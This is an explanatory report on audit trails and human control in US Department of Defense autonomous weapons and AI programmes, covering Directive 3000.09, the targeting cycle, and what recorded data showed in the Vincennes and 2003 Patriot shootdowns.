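# Audit trails and human control in US Department of Defense AI programmes

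## What audit trails and human control mean in a weapons programme

The United States Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys software for the armed forces, and a growing share of it uses artificial intelligence (AI). Some programs pick out vehicles in drone video or rank possible targets, and others steer a missile in its last seconds of flight. When such software is part of a weapon, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the people responsible for the technology be able to audit it. Writers on the subject usually discuss the first requirement as human control. In practice, meeting the second takes an audit trail, which is a set of linked records from which someone who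 was not present can reconstruct what a system and its users did, and why.

### From detection to damage assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the armed services, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to each. It treats targeting as a function of command. Analysts, planners and lawyers take part, but the work serves a commander's objectives. When there is time, the staff write a target into a plan before aircraft take off, which the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge too late for the plan. The difference is the time available, so even a fixed building can be a dynamic target.

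Dynamic targeting has six steps, which officers commonly call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timing of a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone supposedly saw Saddam Hussein in a city neighbourhood. At 2.48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Saddam Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

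Software and people can share the work of finding, fixing and tracking a target, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher that moves between hiding places. To find the launcher, a program can search hours of drone video for the right shape and flag one frame. A person decides where the drone looks and whether the frame is worth examining. Fixing the launcher means establishing what the object is and exactly where it is. Software can compare the video with a radar image and attach coordinates and a confidence score, and an analyst can accept the match or object that the vehicle looks more like a fuel tanker. Tracking is well suited to automation, but it also requires judgment, because when a truck drives under a bridge and a truck comes out, a person or a program has to decide whether it is the same truck.

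In the target step, the staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people nearby and check the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when forces may fire. Software can propose the weapon, run the estimate and rank the launcher against forty other possible targets. A commander approves or refuses the strike. For certain sensitive targets, the decision goes to the President or the Secretary of Defense. To engage the launcher, a crew releases the weapon, and guidance software may then steer it. Someone may still be able to abort the strike if the weapon has a data link and there is enough time. For the assessment, a program can compare images from before and after the strike, while people judge whether the launcher is out of action, whether anyone else died and whether to strike again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that it may take days, weeks or months to learn whether a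 strike had its intended effect.

Military planners estimate a target's dwell time, or how long it will probably stay in one place. The manual ranks targets that are both fleeting and critical among the hardest a joint force faces. If a launcher stays put for ten minutes, every minute an analyst spends on a second image leaves one less to hit it. That is the practical reason for giving steps to software. The reason for keeping people in the early steps is that mistakes there carry through to the later ones. If an analyst or a program mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, good tracking and an accurate weapon only make the strike more likely to hit the tanker.

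### Who selects the target

People who write about military AI describe the person in this sequence as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the particular action. Directive 3000.09 uses none of these phrases, and its categories depend on who selects the target.

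An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets that definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The example is foreign because American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The Harpy's age shows that autonomy in this sense does not depend on modern AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly observes that the usual definition is broad enough to include mundane equipment that has existed for decades.

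Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems also select and engage targets by themselves, but they are designed so that an operator, known as the human on the loop, can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The US Navy's Phalanx gun works this way in its automatic mode, when it detects and fires at missiles closing on a ship while the crew watches. The directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous, whereas the Congressional Research Service contrasts the two, so the number of autonomous weapons the United States has depends on which definition is used.

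A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Switchblade 600, a small drone with a warhead made by the American company AeroVironment, is one example. In earlier versions, an operator did most of the piloting and gave up control only at the final dive, and the guidance system could pursue the selected target even if the data link failed. The Congressional Research Service equates this category with a human in the loop, but the two match only loosely, because a target group can be a particular formation of tanks and one human selection may therefore cover several strikes. A general type of target does not qualify as a group, so a drone with orders to hit any launcher of a certain model in a valley is autonomous.

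Some cases are harder to judge. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. A weapon's category can also depend on how a force uses it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. A specification sheet therefore cannot establish how much control a person had on a given day, which requires a record of the settings and procedures in force at the time.

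Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets but do not themselves release a weapon. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of intelligence on one screen and helps analysts identify possible targets. A person always stands between such a system and a strike, but the system is used in the find, fix and target steps and so helps determine which options reach the commander. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fall. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego raised this gap. He asked how a revised directive would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and the risks of acting on recommendations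 from decision-support systems.

### The three parts of an audit trail

The development record documents a system's data sources, training, model versions, tests and approvals before use. Its main user is the programme office, which buys and manages the system and has to know whether a proposed update alters something that testers have already cleared. Testers need the record to see which conditions the system has and has not faced. Commanders need it to know what the tests covered, because the Department of Defense directive requires combatant commanders, who lead operations in a region or a field such as special operations, to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and approval. If testers tried the launcher-finding program only over desert, a commander in forested country has good reason to trust it less.

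The run-time log is the part the system writes automatically while operating. It records inputs, outputs, settings and times. For the launcher, it might hold the video frame, the flag, the confidence score and the version of the model running that night. Programme offices search the log for faults. Testers use it after a weapon has entered service, because performance in the field can drift from what it was on the range. Under the directive, the department's director of operational testing sets standards for collecting such data. The directive also calls for new tests after further changes to a system, to check that critical safety features still work.

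The decision record shows what a person saw, checked, approved or rejected, and when. A commander could use it the next morning to see whether staff had rejected any of the software's recommendations. If they rejected none over a long period, the software might be excellent, or nobody might be checking its recommendations.

An investigator examining a strike on a fuel tanker needs all three parts of the audit trail, linked by time and version number. The log might show that the program labelled the tanker a launcher with modest confidence. The development record should show whether testers had seen that error before, and the decision record should show whether the analyst ever saw the score. If the parts do not match up, the programme office can blame the operators, the operators can blame the software, and the investigator cannot settle the dispute. An inspector general, the head of the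 department's internal watchdog, would more often look across many strikes or programmes to see whether offices kept the records and followed their own rules. Congress is furthest from the events. Its committees have more use for test results, incident reports and notices of exceptions than for video frames, and they depend largely on what the department sends them.

### Why each requirement needs the other

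Suppose two officers each approve a strike on the launcher. One opens the second image, asks why the confidence score fell and moves the aim point away from a house. The other approves the strike because the system's last thirty recommendations turned out to be right. Psychologists call the second officer's habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. If the system stores only a name, a time and the word "approved", a reviewer cannot tell which officer considered the recommendation carefully, or test a claim that a human made the decision.

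Recording more does not by itself solve the problem. A system could keep every frame, score and click from the second officer's shift, all correctly timed, even if nobody really made the decision. People may then mistake the complete record for proof of human control. The time taken to decide is not a reliable guide either. An officer who has watched the truck for an hour may need only four seconds, and four minutes can pass without anyone looking at the screen.

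The decision that matters may also come well before the weapon fires. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment, as the directive uses the term, does not require manual control of the weapon but means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use it. No one approves the individual target of an autonomous weapon, so there is no such approval to record. A decision record that began at the moment of firing would therefore omit the human part, which is the choice to activate the weapon and what the person knew at that moment about the search area, the time limit and the civilians who might be in the area.

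### What a directive, a memorandum and a statute can bind

The force of these duties depends on the kind of document that contains them. A statute ranks highest, binding both the President and the department until another law changes it. A presidential memorandum can direct agencies across the executive branch, but it cannot override a statute, and a later President can withdraw it. A department directive is standing policy for the Department of Defense alone, so it does not cover other agencies that might use autonomous weapons. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objected that the directive leaves out the CIA and that no government-wide policy exists.

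Officials at several levels issue memoranda, and each memorandum carries only the authority of whoever signed it. President Donald Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It also instructed the director of national intelligence and other agency heads, whom no Pentagon directive could command. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an order on 9 January 2026 about the terms on which companies supply AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such an order binds the department's own staff and reaches a company through the contract it signs. An internal memorandum of 30 November 2026, signed by officials below the secretary, set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. However, a unified combatant command must be authorised by statute,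 as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The signatories added that, without legislation, the secretary could delegate the authorities already available.

The department's two names follow the same ranking. The White House's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), an executive order of 5 September 2025, permits "Department of War" as a secondary title in correspondence, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. Under the order, statutory references to the Department of Defense remain controlling until the law changes, and Congress has not changed it. Cole (2026) reported in *Competing defense bills emerge* on 9 December 2026 that neither the House nor the Senate version of the annual defence bill contained the new name, although Republicans in both chambers had voted for it in earlier drafts.

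Rules can also move into more authoritative documents. The department's ethical principles for AI began as a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense in February 2020, and the 2023 directive incorporated them. Congress has so far mostly added reporting duties to the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, statutes require the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can still waive senior review, the approval that some autonomous weapons need from top officials, but the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. None of these provisions writes the directive's human-judgment standard into law. A 2026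 Senate proposal would do so and would add some of the directive's testing rules, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the proposal's text did not detail what the judgment would look like.

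## What recorded data showed about the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Investigators used machine records to reconstruct decisions to fire well before modern AI. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot and the ship's combat system, Aegis, followed programmed rules and did not learn from data. But their crews had very little time to decide, and in both cases investigators could compare at least some machine data with what the operators had believed.

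### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 6.47 GMT, 27 minutes late, an Airbus A300 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, believed he was firing at an F-14 fighter that was descending towards his ship. He had some reason to suspect an F-14, because Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and the aircraft answered none of the ship's radio warnings.

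Aegis stored data from its radar, command computers and weapons-control computers on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts copied almost all of them and found the data as good as any they had worked with. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry for US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. He compared the tape data with the crew's testimony. His findings make up most of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), a public version that omits the classified passages.

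According to the tapes, the airliner climbed continuously from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it inside its assigned air corridor. Several crew members remembered it descending. The table compares the tapes with what the inquiry heard from three men in the ship's combat information centre, where the captain and his staff worked.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member recalled |
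|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

For most of the flight, the crew had the aircraft's correct altitude. A separate recorder captured the operators' warnings to the aircraft, and the altitudes they read out rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000, then 9,000, then 10,000 at a distance of 20 miles. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who was updating the senior officers over an internal voice circuit, began to report that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire.

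Fogarty could not fully explain those reports. He called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced that a fighter is attacking unconsciously distorts the data to fit. He also thought the coordinator might have read out ranges, which were falling, and that listeners might have mistaken them for altitudes. A recording of the voice circuit might have settled the matter, but Fogarty did not list that circuit among those recorded. An air controller's false memory of 7,800 feet at six miles did come from a true reading, but the radar took it 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as the airliner fell.

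The crew were also wrong about the aircraft's identity. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radio query with a code, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Civil aircraft reply in Mode III. Military aircraft may also reply in Mode II, and the crew associated the Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The tapes contained only a Mode III code for Flight 655, but the identification supervisor saw 1100 on a separate indicator and announced a possible F-14.

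Fogarty traced this mistake to how the indicator worked. When the supervisor selected the airliner near the runway, he also fixed the small area from which the indicator would accept replies. That area stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, though nobody could verify its source. An officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor reported no such flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

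The run-time log was therefore good, but the decision record was weakest for the people whose decisions mattered most. Analysts could reconstruct junior operators' individual button presses, including an officer's repeated failures to complete the sequence for assigning a weapon. They could not extract the same data from the consoles of Rogers and his two senior advisers, so the tapes do not show what those three had called up on their screens.

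The Navy owned the tapes and a Navy laboratory analysed them, so outsiders had to take the analysis on trust. Rogers's own chain of command judged him. Iran did not supply the flight recorder, the wreckage or a passenger list. No other ship had data tapes, although sailors on the frigate USS Sides testified to the same climb and the same Mode III code. The findings still embarrassed the Pentagon. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted that account with Fogarty's, in which the aircraft was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

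### Weak operators or poor displays

When Fogarty's conclusions leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the fault lay with overwrought sailors who had misread their radar data. A good deal of evidence supports that view. The coordinator's console displayed a rising altitude while he was reporting a falling one. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers had the same reading available but passed on the false report without checking it. Another officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. On the Sides, some operators took the contact for an Iranian passenger flight, and an officer judged it no threat to his ship. But the Vincennes, unlike the Sides, was manoeuvring at high speed in a gunfight with one of its guns jammed.

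The equipment made these mistakes easier to make. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers used for the overall picture could display an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. An officer had to look away to a small numerical readout to check altitude. Crowe, who tried to picture the scene in a mock-up of the room, thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment.

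It is harder to argue that Aegis took the decision away from Rogers, because he turned the firing key himself. He had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited when the aircraft reached that distance. He lacked time and a correct report. Fogarty calculated that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers first hearing of a possible threat and making his decision. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, put the real window at less than a minute. The task force commander agreed to the engagement by radio, but he had no usable data link to check the reports from the Vincennes.

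The reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe called the misreading the most puzzling mistake of the day but doubted that it decided the outcome. He argued that the aircraft could still have attacked from 13,000 feet and nine miles away, and that it had come from a military airfield, flown straight at the ship and ignored warnings. The tapes could not resolve this disagreement because it was about what Rogers would have done with a different report.

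Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. He also recommended training that included airliners and research on stress among crews of ships like the Vincennes. The Secretary of Defense approved the recommendations, as amended by the reviewers, and sent them to the Navy for action. He also withdrew the one censure that Crist imposed on an officer. Crowe conceded that "mistakes were made on board Vincennes that day", as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported, but he found no culpable conduct.

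### The Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. Directive 3000.09 now exempts some defensive systems that work this way from senior review.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traced the origins of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot's engineers had adapted the logic of Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among many more aircraft, where a computer is more likely to misidentify an object. Hawley called the logic "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That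 changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army gained confidence in it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed both airmen in the Tornado.

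The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was so broad that it fitted a Tornado beginning its descent. Programmers had based the definition on the many types of missile available worldwide, but the board thought they should have based it on the threat from Iraq. If the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. It had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so their trust resembled automation bias but came from their training.

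Either of two IFF codes might have saved the Tornado. The battery could query the encrypted one, Mode 4, but the board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Nobody had loaded the coalition's unencrypted code, Mode 1, into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications kit was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board suspected that the lack of this kit had made the Mode 1 code harder to obtain. Without the kit, the crew also could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

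British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. They depended on the US Army, which was running its own investigations, for evidence about the battery, and they credited its cooperation for the accuracy of their account. They found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission, and inferred that a power failure was the most likely explanation.

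US Central Command gave a much shorter public explanation based on the same evidence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported the command's conclusion that a transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. Central Command found no negligence and judged that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted those rules among the causes.

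Public accounts leave unclear whether the Patriot battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile but does not state the mode, while Hawley attributes the shootdown to automatic operation. The mode matters because in semi-automatic mode someone must have chosen to fire, whereas in automatic mode the battery could have fired simply because nobody intervened.

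### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. On 2 April the system showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted the crews to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

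There was no ballistic missile. Two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The case also shows a weakness in records of human control. A log of that evening could contain a human order followed by a launch, and a reviewer might reasonably mistake the order for an authorisation to fire. To avoid that mistake, the reviewer would need to know which mode each battery was in and which mode the director believed it was in.

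Much less evidence is public about the Patriot shootdowns than about the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and found that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, all of which had some stake in the findings. Its full report is classified, and the unclassified summary has no timeline like Fogarty's.

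### How much of a decision the Patriot crews had

There was a sound reason for the automatic mode. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too fast for an operator to control each step. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Patriot crews engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

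Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board estimated that, with about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. It considered a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war.

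The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But they believed a missile was coming at their own position and had no other information to check the computer's classification against, so they had almost no grounds for waiting. The view that people were the weak part therefore does not fit them well. In the F/A-18 case a person did make a clear mistake, but it was lethal only because commanders had let the launchers' status determine whether the system fired. The tactical director never decided to shoot at anything and could only choose whether to abort a missile already in flight, so the claim that the design left no real decision is almost literally true here.

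People had made the important choices earlier. Programmers wrote the broad missile criteria, the Army decided how to train its crews, and someone sent a battery to war ahead of its communications equipment. An investigator would have to look for most of these choices in the development record or deployment orders, because a log of the last minute would not show them. Hawley similarly argued that the Army trusted the system naively, failed to prepare crews to supervise it and did not accept that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. He also criticised the automatic mode for giving operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley was not a neutral observer, because the Army had ignored his 1992 warning about the automatic mode. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board also identified the crews' training to trust the system as part of the problem.

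The inquiries led to some specific fixes. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and by May 2004 the RAF was carrying out these recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors and a fix for Mode 4, and was puzzled that Mode 4 had not already been fixed after years of poor results in exercises. It also recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

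That last recommendation is difficult to carry out. Major General Michael Vane, an Army air-defence commander, had asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army still had not fully grasped how Patriot's surroundings differed from Safeguard's. The Board expected Patriot crews in future wars to face aircraft and missiles at the same time, so operators would have more to judge without having more time.

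## Directive 3000.09 and its rule on human judgment

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. No other country had yet published such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty to ban some of them and regulate the rest. A revised version took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the revision, recalled in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that people had misread the original. Campaigners suspected the department of stockpiling autonomous weapons, while many officials believed the directive had banned them. Technology had also advanced, and the war in Ukraine had shown how jamming can disrupt remotely piloted systems. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but the 2023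 version still appears to be the latest published text.

### A duty to make judgment possible

The directive's central rule requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not specify how much judgment a commander must exercise on a given day. A separate clause covers use, and requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

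Neither clause requires a human in the loop, and Horowitz says the drafters left the phrase out intentionally. He imagines a missile fired at enemy aircraft in airspace where communications don't work. After launch, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a target with image-recognition software and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz still sees human judgment in the commander's decision to authorise the use of force and the operator's decision to launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the same reading.

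Officials still describe the rule as requiring a human in the loop. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text contains no such statement. Horowitz thinks people confuse authorising a mission, which somebody always does, with approving each target within it, which nobody has to do. He would stop using the language of loops except for nuclear weapons, where a 2022 policy review includes a commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the President's decisions.

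### Limits on an engagement

If the human decision can come before the weapon has found a target, a commander needs some assurance about what the weapon will do afterwards. The directive therefore requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. For example, a drone ordered to search one valley for 30 minutes should not be searching the next valley an hour later. If a weapon cannot keep within its limits, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.

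Both halves of this rule became stricter in 2023. The 2012 text mentioned only time, and the revision added area and other constraints, which Human Rights Watch welcomed. The 2012 text also allowed a weapon to "seek" an operator's input before continuing, but it must now "obtain" that input. The difference could matter when jamming prevents a reply.

The 2012 directive said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons performed as required. The 2023 version replaced this with "sufficient confidence", which Human Rights Watch criticised as weaker. The new wording is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. But someone must then decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability,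 but gives no figures. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not eliminating risk by never firing.

The definition of an unintended engagement changed too. It used to cover force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and now covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that damage to civilian infrastructure, and the resulting harm to people who depended on it, could go uncounted as a failure. A Pentagon official replied that the drafters had wanted to broaden the definition. The fear has some basis in the wording, but both versions also include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so at least some indirect harm would still count.

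### What operators and auditors must be able to see

A weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version added the example of an interface that could clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot tactical director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 lacked this information. The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, and keep reviewing whether crews and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy.

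The 2023 text added a requirement for the technology and data behind a weapon's hardware and software to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The 2012 list of hardware and software requirements had only safety features, protection against tampering and intrusion, and suitable interfaces and controls. However, the 2012 interface rule called for "traceable" feedback on a system's status, and the revision changed this to "transparent". Feedback can be transparent to an operator without leaving a record for an investigator. The drafters may not have intended to weaken traceability, since they copied the department's AI ethical principles, which include it, into the new text.

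The directive does not define "relevant personnel", which could mean the programme's own engineers, independent testers or an inspector general, who would want different records. The auditing requirement also varies with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders. A radar jammer might therefore face a less demanding requirement than a missile.

Directive 3000.09 does not specify what a run-time log must contain, so an investigator cannot learn from it what data should exist after a strike. One weapon might store only its software version and the time of firing, while another keeps every sensor image, confidence score and change of mode. Their programme offices could describe both as auditable. A practical argument for leaving the contents open is that a single list would suit a ship far better than a small munition that destroys itself on impact.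 Such a munition can leave a log behind only by transmitting one, and a transmission can reveal its position or fail under jamming.

### Tests before and after fielding

The directive requires testing for every weapon within its scope, whether or not the weapon needs senior review. Testers must check the hardware and software, try the weapon under realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, and look for unanticipated behaviour. For AI systems, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Each reprogramming produces another version of the software, so an audit trail has to show which version was running and what testers knew about it.

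After the first round of operational tests, testers must identify any new "operating states" that an update creates. An operating state is the system's status at a given moment, such as standby or ready. Changes in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. The Patriot missiles that killed Lieutenant White launched after a change from standby to ready, which shows why testers examine transitions as well as states. In 2012 the department required integrated testing of every new or revised state, but under the current text further testing is "tailored" and takes place as the director of operational test and evaluation directs.

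That director's standards for collecting data on weapons in service need not be public, and the directive sets no retention period. The data are collected mainly to detect when a weapon or its surroundings have changed enough to need new tests. Such data might show that a drone's accuracy had fallen over 200 engagements, but not what an operator saw before a particular one. An investigator would also need the decision record, which the directive does not require operators to keep.

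### Senior review

For many autonomous weapons, ordinary testing and approval are not enough. The armed service or agency responsible must also submit the weapon to three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The Department of Defense lists what the officials have to verify each time. The main items are these:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
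| Approving officials | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows it in the way planners expect forces to use the weapon | Demonstrations of the interface, training and doctrine show that people can exercise it |
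| Risks and limits | The design keeps to limits of time and area; the design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets | Safety and security features are in place to minimise failures |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests are ready | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate item | A monitoring regime can detect changes in surroundings, data inputs and use |
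| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A working group supports the reviewers. Its members are officials from policy, engineering, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group can also advise a service on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service asks.

Horowitz is right that the directive does not restrict research, prototyping and early experiments, since these happen before formal development. But the glossary defines fielding broadly enough to include prototypes that enter operational use. A service could fly an experimental autonomous drone on a test range without senior approval, but would need that approval before sending the same drone on a combat patrol.

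Commentators differ on how heavy a burden this review is. Horowitz calls it a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should meet. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, called the process "incredibly rigorous". The requirements mostly restate existing rules, as Horowitz says. The harder part is probably getting three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to agree that a weapon meets them.

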